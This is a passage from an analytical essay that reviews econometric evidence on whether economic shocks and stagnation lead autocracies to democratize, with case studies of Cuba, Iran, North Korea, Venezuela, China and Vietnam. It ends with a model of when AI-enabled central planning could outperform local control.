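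Suppose, with invented numbers, that democracy is worth 20 to the citizen and that a protest has a 30 percent chance of success. If the protest fails, the citizen loses 10 in a good year, mostly in earnings, and 6 in a bad one. In a good year the expected gain is 6 (0.3 × 20) and the expected loss is 7 (0.7 × 10), so the citizen stays home. In a bad year the expected loss falls to 4.2 (0.7 × 6), so the citizen protests.

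The ruler could offer cheap food or lower taxes instead of democracy. But everyone knows that the harvest will recover, and that people will again have more to lose by protesting, so the ruler can take the concessions back. Citizens therefore demand a change in the rules, which is harder to reverse. The argument depends on the shock being temporary.

### From rainfall to income to politics

Brückner and Ciccone (2011), in *Rain and the Democratic Window of Opportunity*, used rainfall to test this theory on 41 sub-Saharan African countries from 1980 to 2004. Many of these countries depended on farming, so rainfall affected their income, but political instability could not affect rainfall. Economists call a variable used in this way an "instrument" for income.

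The first step is to estimate how rain affects income. Brückner and Ciccone compared each country with its own average and long-run trend, and removed any changes shared by the whole region in a given year. In their 2008 draft, they estimated that a 30 percent fall in rainfall lowered income per person by about 2.8 percent in the same year. Two years later the effect had almost disappeared, so the shock was temporary.

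Brückner and Ciccone then estimated how rain affects politics, using the Polity score, which rates countries from −10 (most autocratic) to +10 (most democratic). The same fall in rainfall raised the score by about half a point soon afterwards.

Dividing the political effect by the income effect gives about 0.19 points on the 20-point scale for each 1 percent of lost income. That is 0.9 percent of the scale, the same as the main estimate in the published version. Brückner and Ciccone also estimated that a 1 percent loss of income raised the chance of a transition to democracy by 1.3 percentage points, a large effect given that the average chance in any year was 3.6 percent. Madagascar, for example, moved to free elections after a severe drought in 1990.

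### What has to be true for the rainfall test to work

The division is valid only if rain affects politics only through income. Brückner and Ciccone describe two ways this assumption could fail. Heavy rain floods roads and makes it harder for people to organize, so a dry year could help the opposition even if nobody became poorer. Droughts also lead rural families to send young men to the cities, where joining a protest is easier.

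They checked this by looking at the half of the countries where farming was less important. Rain had no clear effect on income or democracy there. If dry roads helped protesters, they should have helped in these countries too. The check is useful but not conclusive, because the more agricultural countries may also have had worse roads.

A later study, Ciccone and Ismailov's *Rainfall, Agricultural Output and Persistent Democratization* (2021), provides better evidence against the flooding explanation. It covers the most agricultural fifth of the world's countries since 1945. Crops there suffered in very wet and very dry years, and democratization became more likely after both. If flooded roads protected dictators, very wet years should have made democratization less likely. Ciccone and Ismailov also found that the effect on democracy lasted long after harvests had recovered, as Acemoglu and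 Robinson's theory allows.

The migration of young men to the cities remains a problem for the method, since floods can drive people off the land too. Even a small political effect that doesn't come through income would badly distort the result. A 30 percent fall in rainfall reduces income by less than 3 percent, and the method attributes the drought's whole political effect to that loss. Hunger, higher food prices and crowded cities may all contribute to that effect.

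### Temperature and export prices

Burke and Leigh used shocks from rainfall, temperature and the world prices of each country's commodity exports in data on 154 countries from 1963 to 2007. They found that slower growth made a move toward democracy more likely in the short run. They defined such a move as a rise of at least 3 points in the Polity score within three years.

The table shows how much a loss of one percentage point of growth raised the chance of such a move, depending on which shock was used for the estimate. The estimates cover about 120 countries up to 2001. In an average year the chance was about 4 percent.

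| Source of the change in growth | Added chance, percentage points | 95 percent margin |
|---|---|---|
| Any cause (plain correlation) | 0.1 | 0.0 to 0.2 |
| Rainfall | 1.1 | −0.5 to 2.8 |
| Temperature | 1.7 | 0.2 to 3.3 |
| Export prices | 0.0 | −1.2 to 1.2 |
| All three shocks together | 1.4 | 0.2 to 2.6 |

Temperature produces most of the effect. The rainfall estimate is similar in size but could easily be due to chance, because rainfall was only weakly related to growth in this larger group of countries. When a shock barely changes growth, the method divides by a number close to zero, which makes the estimate unreliable.

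The export-price estimate has the same weakness, but Burke and Leigh also report a version that avoids it. When their measure of income included what a country's exports can buy abroad, export prices strongly affected income. The estimated effect on democracy was still almost exactly zero, with a margin of about 0.1 percentage points either way.

This test works only if a country can't influence world prices and those prices affect its politics only through income. A big exporter such as Saudi Arabia can move the oil price, but few countries can do this. Foreign powers may also lose interest in a dictator whose copper or oil becomes cheap, but that should make a price fall more dangerous for the ruler.

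The contrast between weather and prices may reflect who loses the money. Bad weather hits farm families directly, whereas a fall in export prices often hits the government or a few large companies first. If so, these results give more support to the idea that citizens demand change when they become poorer than to the idea that rulers fall when the government runs out of money. That is some evidence against the view that cheap oil was enough to end the Soviet Union. But most countries in the sample were not oil exporters with huge foreign debts, and the effect of a one-year price change is a poor guide to the effect of the long slump in oil prices after 1985.

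### Why the estimates are so large

In Burke and Leigh's results, the estimate based on all three shocks is about 17 times the plain correlation. In the African data, the shock-based estimate is more than 20 times the plain correlation. Brückner and Ciccone give three possible reasons for the gap. Temporary losses may have a stronger effect than permanent ones, as their theory predicts. Income figures for poor countries are unreliable, which weakens any correlation based on them. And people may invest more when they expect a dictatorship to reform, which would hide part of the effect of recessions on its survival.

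All three may be true, but they have to explain a very large gap. Weather probably also affects politics in some ways that have little to do with national income. The estimates are imprecise too. In the 2008 draft, the 95 percent confidence interval for the effect of a 10 percent loss of income runs from almost no improvement in the Polity score to more than 3.5 points. The direction of the effect is therefore more credible than its size.

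### The fall of a regime and what replaces it

A higher Polity score does not show whether the economy ended the old regime or only influenced what came next. In *Diffusion or Confusion?* (2016), Houle and colleagues studied these steps separately for 125 autocracies between 1875 and 2004, estimating first the chance that an autocracy broke down in a given year and then the chance that democracy followed.

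On average, 7.8 percent of the autocracies broke down each year, and about a quarter of those breakdowns led to democracy. Slow growth over the previous three years made a breakdown more likely, but even a severe contraction raised the yearly risk only to about 10 percent. Debt and banking crises also raised the risk. Neither slow growth nor these crises clearly changed what followed a breakdown.

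Being surrounded by democracies made an autocracy more likely to become a democracy if it fell, but no more likely to fall. An autocracy that fell had about a 50 percent chance of becoming a democracy if half of its neighbors had become democratic in the past year. This would help explain why so many of the autocracies that fell in the 1980s became democracies.

Houle and colleagues then repeated the analysis with rainfall as an instrument, using 113 autocracies from 1960 to 2006. Poor rains lowered growth, and the lower growth made breakdowns more likely but had no clear effect on what followed. The analysis rests on the same assumption as the African study, and its estimate is again much larger than the plain correlation, about 17 times as large. The rainfall data also include only 241 breakdowns, too few to rule out an effect on what followed.

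They also tried growth in the rest of the world as an instrument, since a small country cannot cause a global recession. A standard test with this instrument showed no sign that the plain correlation was misleading, although the same test with rainfall indicated that it was. The new instrument is also imperfect, because a global recession may weaken a dictator's foreign supporters, but the disagreement between the two results is another reason to doubt the largest estimates.

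They also count any irregular removal of a leader as a breakdown, so they partly measure the risk to leaders rather than to regimes.

Crises also cluster among neighboring countries. Only 8 percent of autocracies had a growth crisis when none of their neighbors did, compared with 68 percent when all of them did. Governments that face the same regional slump are not independent tests, so the evidence is weaker than the number of countries suggests.

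### State control, emigration and inequality

The average effect of economic crises on autocracies may hide large differences between them. Tang, Huhe and Zhou argue in *Contingent Democratization* (2017) that crises are less likely to lead to democracy where the state has extensive control over the economy. A government that runs the banks and the biggest employers can protect its supporters and make others bear the losses. Business owners who depend on state contracts also have less freedom to defect.

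Wright studied whether citizens can leave. People who could earn more in a nearby country may respond to a crisis by emigrating instead of protesting. Few autocracies publish reliable figures on this, so Wright used three indirect measures: the amount of trade expected from a country's geography, its neighbors' wealth, and the number of people who had left over the past ten years.

All three gave similar results. In countries whose geography favored little trade, the yearly chance of democratization was 1.5 percent without a crisis, 2.5 percent after a contraction of 5 percent, and more than 9 percent after a contraction of 10 percent. In countries open to trade, a crisis made no clear difference. Wright's main example is Zimbabwe, where Robert Mugabe stayed in power during the crisis that began in 1999 while up to three million people, or nearly a quarter of the population, may have left.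 In one survey in South Africa, 58 percent of migrants gave political reasons for leaving.

This approach assumes that geography affects democratization only by making emigration easier. But trade also brings in foreign money and ideas, and rich neighbors may support a dictator they find useful. The result weakens when Wright controls for regime type, and it is no longer statistically significant in the trade data. East Germany is an exception, because the sudden flight of its citizens through Hungary in 1989 encouraged those who stayed to protest. Emigration may endanger a regime that has built its authority on preventing it, even though it may protect one that has allowed it for years.

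Kotschy and Sunde (2021), in *Income Shocks, Inequality, and Democracy*, examined inequality in 130 countries between 1960 and 2014. They defined a shock as income falling at least 5 percent below a smooth trend, and checked whether countries democratized in the three years after it. They measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same income and 1 if one person has all of it.

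Economic shocks made democratization more likely in countries with a Gini above about 0.46, and less likely in more equal ones. The estimated effect ranges from −8 percentage points in the most equal country to +8 in the most unequal using the Polity score, and from −17 to +13 using another measure of democracy. Malawi and Zambia, both very unequal, ended autocratic rule after economic shocks around 1990. Kazakhstan and Uganda, which were more equal, had repeated shocks in the 1990s but did not become more democratic.

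Kotschy and Sunde argue that there is more to fight over in an unequal country, and they find that shocks there are more likely to cause riots. This explains why shocks should matter less in equal countries, but it explains less clearly why shocks should make democracy less likely there. They also have to assume that nobody foresaw the shocks and that politics did not cause them. This is a strong assumption, because a fall of more than 5 percent below trend often results from a war or a political crisis.

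The communist governments of eastern Europe fit these findings poorly. They controlled almost the whole economy, and most estimates put their Gini coefficients in the 1980s between 0.2 and 0.3. By both measures, an economic crisis should have been less dangerous to them than to most autocracies. Only their closed borders were a reason to expect the opposite. Either something other than the economy, such as the loss of Soviet protection, was unusually important there, or averages drawn mostly from poor market economies are a bad guide to planned ones.

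### Whether good years protect autocrats

The evidence is less clear on whether fast growth makes an autocrat safer than ordinary growth does. In Wright's data, growth of 5 percent a year instead of zero cut the odds of democratization by more than half. Kotschy and Sunde found no effect when income rose at least 5 percent above its trend. Burke and Leigh's estimates suggest that slowdowns matter more than accelerations, but the difference could be due to chance.

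These findings may be compatible, because Wright compares growing economies with stagnant ones, while Kotschy and Sunde compare unusually good years with normal ones. Steady growth may protect a ruler even if an occasional boom adds nothing. If so, a technology's effect on a ruler's survival would depend largely on whether it raised growth year after year.

### Do autocracies grow more slowly?

Economic failure can be a general weakness of autocracy only if autocracies tend to perform worse than democracies. Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues (2019) estimate in *Democracy Does Cause Growth* that democratization raises income per person by about 20 percent in the long run. Spread over 25 years, that is about 0.7 percentage points of extra growth a year.

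This estimate is difficult mainly because countries often become democratic after a recession. Income usually recovers under any government, so in a simple comparison the recovery would look like an effect of democracy. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore compared countries with similar recent growth, some of which became democratic and some of which did not. They got similar results with other methods, including one that uses an instrument for democracy. Their finding is hard to dismiss, but it is an average across very different autocracies.

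Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu argue in *The Personalist Penalty* (2025) that autocracies in which one person holds most of the power account for most of the difference. These grow more slowly than democracies, while autocracies in which a party or other institutions limit the leader grow about as fast. Knutsen and Djuve found that crises encourage rulers to seize extra powers, so slow growth could lead to personal rule as well as result from it.

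If Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu are right, slow growth is a weakness of personal dictatorships rather than of autocracy in general. The Soviet Union after Stalin was not a personal dictatorship, and its stagnation was due more to central planning than to one man's power. A party that shares power among its leaders and allows markets may face no growth penalty.

Official figures probably overstate economic growth in autocracies. Luis Martínez, in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (2022), compared countries' reported growth with satellite measurements of their brightness at night. For the same increase in light, autocracies reported more growth than democracies. Martínez estimated that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35 percent, so reported growth of 5 percent would mean actual growth of about 3.7 percent.

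This also affects studies of crises. If autocrats hide recessions, some crisis years will appear as normal ones in the data, and the estimated effect of a crisis will be too small. But a new government has less reason to protect its predecessor's statistics, so crises that ended a regime may be better recorded than crises that a regime survived. That would make the estimated effect too large.

### Short shocks and long stagnation

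Measures of economic crisis tend to miss slow decline, and most of these studies share that weakness.

| Study | What counts as a bad economy | Ten years of 1 percent growth |
|---|---|---|
| Brückner and Ciccone | Income below the country's own trend | Normal |
| Kotschy and Sunde | Income at least 5 percent below a smooth trend | No shock |
| Wright | Falling income over two years | No crisis |
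| Houle and colleagues | Low average growth over three years | Slightly worse than usual |

Wright comes closest to testing duration, by counting how many years in a row an economy had shrunk. In countries with little trade, the yearly chance of democratization rose from 1.3 percent without a crisis to 3.0 percent after five years of crisis. But once Wright accounted for the crisis's depth, its length no longer had a clear effect. Five years of shrinking output is also much worse than anything the Soviet Union went through before 1990.

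The plain correlation in Houle and colleagues' data gives a rough estimate of stagnation's possible effect. If growth were 1 percent instead of 3 percent, the yearly risk of breakdown would rise from 7.8 to about 8.4 percent, and the ten-year risk from 56 to 58 percent. The larger estimates based on rainfall do not apply to lasting stagnation, because they measure the effect of a loss that people expect to be temporary.

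Acemoglu and Robinson's theory suggests that a permanent decline could be less dangerous to a ruler than a drought. If times stay hard, citizens can keep threatening to protest, so the ruler has to keep any promise of subsidies or lower taxes, and the citizens have less need to demand democracy. Stagnation could still bring down a government by using up its credit or its leaders' confidence over twenty years, but a study of yearly shocks would not detect that effect.

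## Regimes that outlasted economic failure

Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Venezuela have all had deeper slumps than the Soviet Union had before 1991, yet economic failure has not ended any of their regimes. These four cases are the best evidence against the strong claim that an autocracy without growth will eventually fall. China and Vietnam also weaken the claim, because their communist parties escaped stagnation by adopting markets and stayed in power.

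### Cuba: blackouts, emigration and an oil blockade

Cuba's economy was shrinking before the United States cut off its oil. Output fell by 1.9 percent in 2023, 1.1 percent in 2024 and 3.8 percent in 2025, according to Infobae's *Cuba enfrentará una contracción del 10.3% del PIB* (2026). CEPAL, the UN's economic commission for Latin America and the Caribbean, projects further falls of 10.3 percent in 2026 and 5.1 percent in 2027 in its *Estudio Económico de América Latina y el Caribe 2026* (2026). That would leave the economy about a fifth smaller in 2027 than in 2022.

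The blockade explains most of the 2026 collapse. *With Maduro Gone, Is Cuba Ready to Fall?* (Bustamante, 2026) estimates that Cuba needed about 100,000 barrels of oil a day in 2025. It produced 40,000 and got 35,000 from Venezuela and 20,000 from Mexico. The Venezuelan oil stopped after American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3. Mexico suspended its shipments six days later under American pressure, as CiberCuba's *Cuba and Haiti drag down the growth of Latin America in 2026* (2026) reports. Airports ran out of aviation fuel, and 61 percent fewer foreign visitors came in the first half of the year. At the end of 2025, CEPAL had still expected the economy to grow by 0.1 percent, according to 14ymedio's *La Cepal pronostica una caída del 10,3% de la economía cubana* (2026).

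The power cuts also have older causes. For years the government built hotels that stood mostly empty while its power stations decayed, as elDiarioAR's *Cuba, una isla apagada entre dos élites que negocian al filo* describes. By early December 2026 the whole grid had collapsed nine times that year, and on December 2 it could supply only about 40 percent of demand. In November, people in the province of Villa Clara went more than 72 hours without electricity or drinking water.

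More than a million people have left Cuba, a country of about 11 million, since 2022. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *BTI 2026 Country Report* (2026) attributes this to poverty and to lost hope after the government crushed the street protests of July 2021 and courts sentenced some protesters to up to 30 years in prison.

In June 2026 Cuban President Miguel Díaz-Canel told his party that some obstacles "don't come from outside", as Blackburn (2026) reports in *Cuba's President Miguel Díaz-Canel admits 'urgent changes' needed to overcome crisis*. He mentioned China and Vietnam as possible models. The government then approved 176 reforms, promising more room for private firms and foreign investors and changes to banking, farming and foreign trade. Within about two months several provinces had brought back price controls that the government had promised to drop. The consultancy Oxford Economics expects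 supply shortages and social unrest to limit the reforms' effect, according to Infobae (2026).

The Cuban regime was still in power on December 2, 2026, when Díaz-Canel opened an energy conference in Havana (América TeVé, *Díaz-Canel promete empleo y “justicia social” con la transición energética*, 2026). Talks with Washington had begun by March but had produced no agreement. The legal aid group Cubalex counted 253 protests in June, the most since its count began in 2022 (14ymedio, *Cinco años después del 11J, el régimen refuerza la represión*, 2026). Another monitoring group counted 12 in November, half as many as in October (Diario Las Américas, *La represión en Cuba sube 104 % interanual en noviembre*, 2026). The two groups may count differently, so these numbers don't show how far protest declined, but neither group describes a movement close to taking power.

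The Cuban regime has already survived a slump like the one forecast for 2026. The economist Pedro Monreal expected output to fall by 15 percent that year, close to the 14.9 percent drop of 1993, according to 14ymedio's *La economía cubana sufrirá una caída del PIB* (2026). The 1993 drop came soon after Cuba lost its Soviet subsidies and was part of a fall of about a third over four years. After a riot in Havana in August 1994, Fidel Castro let about 35,000 people leave on rafts and small boats. He also legalized the dollar, opened farmers' markets and brought in tourists.

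### Iran: mass protests, then a war

Iran's largest protests in decades began on December 28, 2025, after its currency collapsed, and spread to dozens of cities. The government shut down the internet and mobile networks on January 8 (UN News, 2026), and security forces fired on the crowds. By mid-January, the security forces had cleared most of the streets.

The Iranian government put the death toll at 3,117. In *Iran Protests Death Toll* (2026), Iran Human Rights had documented at least 3,428 killings and considered the true number much higher. By January 28, another rights agency had confirmed 6,221 deaths, was investigating 17,091 more, and had recorded 42,324 arrests, according to the British government's *Country bulletin Iran*. A UN fact-finding mission called it the deadliest crackdown on protesters since the 1979 revolution.

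On February 28 the United States and Israel attacked Iran. They killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and his son Mojtaba succeeded him in March. The regime survived its leader's death, as Egypt's did in 1981. An American naval blockade then cut off most of Iran's oil exports.

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) expects Iran's output to fall by 7.6 percent in 2026 and inflation to reach 78.6 percent, according to Infobae's *El FMI prevé una contracción de la economía de Irán* (2026). The Institute of International Finance, a banking association, forecasts a fall of 9 percent for the fiscal year to March 2027. In October, prices were 89 percent higher than a year earlier, and food prices 120 percent higher. President Masoud Pezeshkian said on television in November, "We have no money." Hindustan Times' *A ‘Silent War’ Grips Iran as Its Economy Strains Under U.S. Blockade* reported that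 the authorities had cut supplies of cheap flour and bread in seven of the 31 provinces.

Even so, analysts still thought the regime was in control as December began. GZERO Media saw no obvious sign that anyone inside Iran was about to topple it. The Revolutionary Guards, the force that protects the regime, were adding volunteer units to put down protests. Many leaders believed they had to kill or be killed, which made a negotiated exit unlikely. The Institute of International Finance thought economic pressure alone was unlikely to force major concessions, according to Khaleej Times' *Iran economy to shrink 9% in 2026-27* (2026). The analyst Kamran Bokhari was less sure of the regime's strength. He described a "slow meltdown" and pointed to public quarrels among hardliners and possible cracks in the security forces, Arab News reported.

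### Why Cuba and Iran are not clean tests

Cuba and Iran both faced American blockades, and Iran also fought a war, so neither case isolates the effect of stagnation on an autocracy. A blockade can impoverish a country in months, whereas planning failures take decades. A blockade also gives rulers someone else to blame. Bertelsmann Stiftung expected American pressure to help Cuba's hardliners, who could say that a besieged island cannot allow dissent.

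It is also too early to count either regime as a survivor of the 2026 crisis. Pei and Adesnik found a delay of 18 to 30 months, so a regime brought down by a crisis that began in January 2026 would fall between July 2027 and July 2028. Older cases are therefore better evidence.

### North Korea: famine without a revolt

North Korea is a better test because nobody invaded or blockaded it and its slump lasted nine years. Around 1990 the Soviet Union stopped selling it cheap oil and began to demand payment in hard currency. Factories, tractors and fertilizer plants ran short of fuel. South Korea's central bank estimates that North Korean output fell every year from 1990 to 1998, by about 30 percent in total.

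Most people in North Korea's cities depended on state food rations. The rationing system was already failing when floods destroyed crops in 1995 and 1996. Stephan Haggard and Marcus Noland estimate in *Famine in North Korea* (2007) that the famine killed between 600,000 and 1 million people, or 3 to 5 percent of the population. Other estimates range from about 240,000 to more than 3 million.

Kim Jong Il inherited power in North Korea from his father in 1994. During the famine of the 1990s, he gave the army first claim on food and money. China sent grain and fuel, and foreign donors sent food. Haggard and Noland found that as the aid arrived, the government bought less food abroad, which freed hard currency for other uses. Officials also tolerated illegal markets, where many people traded to survive. In 1995 Kim disbanded an army corps after what some defectors describe as a planned coup,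 but the famine set off no known mass protest.

This does not fit the argument that hard times encourage protest by giving people less to lose. In the earlier example, a bad year cut what a person would lose in a failed protest from 10 to 6. In North Korea, a failed protest could mean execution and a prison camp for the protester's family. If that counts as a loss of 1,000, a bad harvest might reduce it to 996, which is still enough to deter protest. Hungry people also had to spend their days looking for food.

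### Venezuela: Maduro lost his voters but kept the army

Venezuela's economy shrank by about three-quarters between 2013 and 2020, by the IMF's estimates, one of the largest declines ever recorded in a country at peace. Oil output had begun to fall and the government's price controls had emptied the shops well before the United States banned imports of Venezuelan oil in 2019. Prices rose by about 130,000 percent in 2018, according to Venezuela's own central bank. Nearly 8 million of the country's roughly 30 million people left.

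Maduro stayed in office throughout. He survived mass protests in 2014 and 2017 and a challenge from Juan Guaidó, whom more than fifty governments recognized as president. In July 2024 the opposition published tally sheets from most of the country's voting machines, showing that its candidate had won the presidential election with about two-thirds of the vote. The electoral authority declared Maduro the winner anyway, and the army stood by him.

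American forces removed Maduro in a raid in January 2026, when the economy was recovering. The government had relaxed price controls and let people use dollars from about 2019, and the economy grew 8.9 percent in 2025, according to CEPAL. The regime initially survived his removal. His vice president, Delcy Rodríguez, took over as head of an interim government, and most of the old officials kept their posts.

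Venezuela's economic failure probably cost Maduro the election, but an election can remove a ruler only if the army accepts the result.

### What kept these regimes in power

A government can lose most of its income and still pay the people who protect it. Suppose a state earns 20 units of hard currency and spends 3 on its security forces and 17 on imported food, fuel and machinery for everyone else. If its exports fall by 75 percent, it has 5 left. It can still spend 3 on the security forces, which leaves 2 for everyone else, a cut of 88 percent.

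In Iran this money comes from oil. GZERO Media estimates that about 200,000 barrels a day still leave the country by land and through smuggling, although the Institute of International Finance says crude exports were close to zero by September. At $80 a barrel, 200,000 barrels a day would earn nearly $6 billion a year. In Cuba, the military owns GAESA, a holding company with interests in all the main industries that earn foreign currency. According to CubaNet, leaked documents show that GAESA has more than $18 billion in reserves, about twice what Cuba earned from exports in 2025. That figure is hard to reconcile with Bustamante's view that Cuba cannot afford oil at world prices, unless the military is keeping the money for itself. Bustamante expects the security forces to have first claim on whatever oil remains.

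| | Money for the security forces | People leaving | Foreign patron | Organized opposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuba, 2020s | Military-owned companies | More than 1 million since 2022 | Venezuela, until January 2026 | Weak and divided |
| Iran, 2026 | Smuggled oil | Many doctors and other professionals | Mostly diplomatic support from Russia and China | No single organization |
| North Korea, 1990s | First claim on the state's food and money | Very few | China | None |
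| Venezuela, 2014–25 | Oil and gold | Nearly 8 million | Russia, China and Cuba | Strong, with a popular leader |

Emigration probably helped the governments of Cuba and Venezuela survive, since many who left might otherwise have protested, as Wright's statistics would suggest. Emigrants also send money home. But North Korea's regime survived with closed borders, Iran's with little practical help from its partners, and Venezuela's against a well-organized opposition. All four regimes, however, kept paying their security forces.

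Paying soldiers and police is not enough, however. East Germany's soldiers and secret police were still getting their wages in October 1989, but its leaders did not order them to fire on the crowds in Leipzig. Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way argue in *Revolution and Dictatorship* (2022) that regimes born in violent revolutions, such as those in Cuba, Iran, China and Vietnam, last longer because they destroy rival organizations early and build armies loyal to the cause. East Germany's rulers owed their power to Soviet troops instead. This explanation is plausible, but the Soviet regime also came from a violent revolution, and in August 1991 its soldiers would not storm the Russian parliament.

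Paying the security forces may also protect a regime less than it seems to. According to GZERO Media, Iran's leaders most fear a revolt in the countryside, where they recruit many of the young men who break up protests. Bread rationing could hit those men's families hardest.

### Counting the regimes that did not fall

Almost all the autocracies that fell in the 1980s had economic trouble, but this does not show that the trouble caused their fall, because autocracies that survived may have had just as much. Drawing that conclusion from the fallen regimes alone is a selection error, and the invented figures below show how large the error can be.

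| | Fell | Survived | Share that fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stagnating autocracies | 20 | 60 | 25% |
| Growing autocracies | 5 | 15 | 25% |

Of the 25 autocracies that fell, 20 (80 percent) had stagnated. But 80 percent of all the autocracies had stagnated, so stagnation made no difference to their chances of falling. The 1980s were a little like this, because the debt crisis hit most of Latin America and much of Africa, and the planned economies of eastern Europe slowed down together.

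The survival of regimes such as Cuba's and North Korea's does not show that economic failure is harmless, either. If 28 of the 80 stagnating autocracies had fallen instead of 20, stagnation would have raised the risk from 25 to 35 percent, but 52 would still have survived. Judging the effect of stagnation requires comparing the rates at which autocracies fall with and without it.

The communist countries allow a rough version of this comparison. Fifteen communist parties held power at the start of 1989, not counting Soviet client governments in Africa, Afghanistan, Cambodia and South Yemen. By the end of 1991, ten had lost their monopoly on power. The parties of China, Vietnam and Laos, which had turned decisively to markets, kept theirs. So did two of the other twelve, those of Cuba and North Korea.

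The ten falls are weaker support for the economic explanation than they appear to be, because they were not independent events. Several of these governments had relied on Soviet troops, and each fall encouraged protesters in the next country. Hungary and Yugoslavia had also gone partway toward markets, but their regimes still fell. Cuba and North Korea, the two survivors that had kept central planning, soon had deeper slumps than most of the countries whose regimes fell.

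### China and Vietnam: growth under one party

China began its market reforms in December 1978, two years after Mao Zedong's death. Local officials let farm families work their own plots, deliver a fixed quota to the state and keep or sell the rest. The grain harvest grew by a third in six years. The government also let foreign companies build factories in special zones on the coast, and local governments set up thousands of small firms that produced for the market.

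State factories moved to markets through a system with two prices. Suppose a steel mill must deliver 100 tonnes to the state at 50 a tonne but may sell any extra on the market at 80. Its manager has a reason to produce more, and planners still get their 100 tonnes. In effect, the state promised not to raise the target each time a factory beat it. Soviet managers had learned not to believe such a promise. The market also produced the prices that Mises said planners lacked.

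The economist Barry Naughton called this process *Growing Out of the Plan* (1995). If the mill's quota stays at 100 tonnes while its output grows by 10 percent a year from 120 tonnes, the state's share falls from 83 percent to 32 percent in ten years, even though no one abolishes the plan. China's economy grew by nearly 10 percent a year for three decades.

Growth did not protect the party from every danger. In 1989, after a decade of rapid growth, prices were rising by nearly 20 percent a year and many people were angry about corruption. Huge crowds filled Tiananmen Square in Beijing, and the party stayed in power by sending in the army, which killed hundreds of people, perhaps thousands. China shows that a party can combine markets with one-party rule, though the party there also used force to keep power.

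Vietnam and Cuba lost Soviet aid at about the same time, and both were under an American embargo, in Vietnam's case until 1994. Vietnam's communist party had announced economic reforms in 1986, when inflation was several hundred percent. The party returned farming to families in 1988 and freed most prices in 1989, the year Vietnam became a major rice exporter. In 1991 Vietnam's economy grew by about 6 percent, while Cuba's shrank by about 10 percent. The party still allows no opposition.

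China and Vietnam could introduce markets more easily than the Soviet Union or Cuba could. About seven in ten Chinese workers farmed in 1978, and Vietnam was similarly rural, so giving land to families quickly made most people better off. Only about one in five Soviet workers farmed in the 1980s, and many of the others worked in factories that needed subsidies to survive. Cuba also depended more on Soviet aid than Vietnam did.

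Still, ruling parties could escape stagnation long before AI. The Chinese and Vietnamese parties, two of the most repressive in the world, did so by allowing markets. If AI made central planning work well, it would give rulers another way to get growth, though some of them could already have got it from markets. Planning would appeal to them mainly for political reasons, because markets create business owners with money of their own. Cuba's government has known about both examples for decades, yet it restricted private firms again at the end of 2024. Bertelsmann Stiftung judges that it did so mainly because it feared the political consequences.

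### When economic opening brings more repression

In *Strong economies, strongman leaders* (2026), the political scientist José Kaire finds that repression rose after economic opening in about half of all autocracies, including Mexico, Malaysia and Senegal. Many economists had expected markets to weaken dictators, because people who did not depend on the state for jobs and credit would be freer to organize against it.

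Kaire argues that opening the economy threatens the officials and officers who already share power, because new business owners and opposition leaders may gain a share of it. If these insiders are strong enough to stage a coup, the ruler has to compensate them, and one way is to repress outsiders. Mexico's presidents, for example, repressed opponents they had long tolerated, to reassure party leaders who disliked the economic reforms. A ruler whose insiders are too weak to stage a coup doesn't need to compensate them.

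The figure of one half is hard to interpret without knowing how often repression rose in autocracies that did not open their economies. If it also rose in about half of them, opening may have made no difference. The explanation based on elites is more informative because it predicts which autocracies should become more repressive.

Cuba may be a test of Kaire's theory. Kaire thinks that party and military insiders there have become stronger since the late 2010s, so the 2026 reforms could bring more repression. In June, when Díaz-Canel presented the reforms, Cubalex recorded 319 acts of repression, the most since it began counting in 2022. But it also recorded its highest number of protests that month, and the protests alone could explain the crackdown.

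Kaire sees a related process in China's AI industry. Xi Jinping has put a close ally in charge of the commission that oversees it, promoted companies that follow his priorities and disciplined entrepreneurs who are more independent. If the owners of the promoted companies depend on him for their success, they could become a new base of support and reduce his dependence on older party elites, though Kaire says nobody yet knows how far this has gone. By Kaire's logic, Xi would then have less need to repress outsiders to keep those elites loyal. But China would also move closer to one-person rule, which Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu associate with slower growth.

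## Models and simulations of AI-assisted planning

The communist parties of China and Vietnam escaped stagnation by giving up most of their economic planning. With good enough AI, a ruling party might keep planning the economy and still get growth. No country runs its economy this way, so economists have studied the idea mainly through models and simulations.

### When a headquarters should take control

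*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) models a firm with a headquarters and several local managers, such as a chain of cafes, to study who should own the cafes. Managers can put effort into learning what people in the neighborhood like to eat, but no contract can specify this effort in advance. The headquarters and the managers first agree on who owns what, then each decides how much effort to make, and finally they divide the earnings.

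The model uses the Shapley value, which pays each party the average of what it adds over all the orders in which the parties could have joined the business. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cafe earns 100 if the manager and the headquarters work together, 20 if the manager owns it and works alone, and nothing without a manager. A manager who owns the cafe adds 20 by joining first and 100 by joining second, for an average of 60. A manager who does not own it adds nothing by joining first and 100 by joining second, for an average of 50. Because owners can earn money alone, they gain more than non-owners from learning about their customers.

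Central ownership instead lets headquarters coordinate the cafes, for example by moving stock between them. The coordination multiplier, λ, is the factor by which the value of a little extra effort rises when headquarters directs several cafes together. Local autonomy, α, is the value of that effort to a manager working alone, as a share of its value when the manager and headquarters run that one cafe together. It ranges from 0 to 1. With two managers, central ownership is better whenever λ exceeds 1 + 3α.

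Hayek's argument changes this result. Suppose only the manager knows the neighborhood, and a cafe is worthless without this knowledge. If headquarters owns the cafe, it gains nothing from ownership, while the manager loses the fallback and puts in less effort. The manager should therefore own the cafe.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI can make such knowledge transferable by reading old paper records, learning skills from transcripts of experts at work, and finding patterns that no person would notice. A shopkeeper used to know better than a distant executive which customers wanted peppermint ice cream, but a retailer with detailed sales data may now know better than the shopkeeper. Once headquarters can acquire the knowledge along with the cafe, the condition λ > 1 + 3α applies again.

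### How much a headquarters can handle

Headquarters may still be unable to process everything it receives. For a firm with many similar units, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig show that central ownership is better if

λ > (N/K)(1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

Here N is the number of local units, each with its own manager, and K is the number of units that headquarters can process in time to coordinate them. λ and α mean the same as before. When there are two units and headquarters can fully process both, the formula becomes 1 + 3α.

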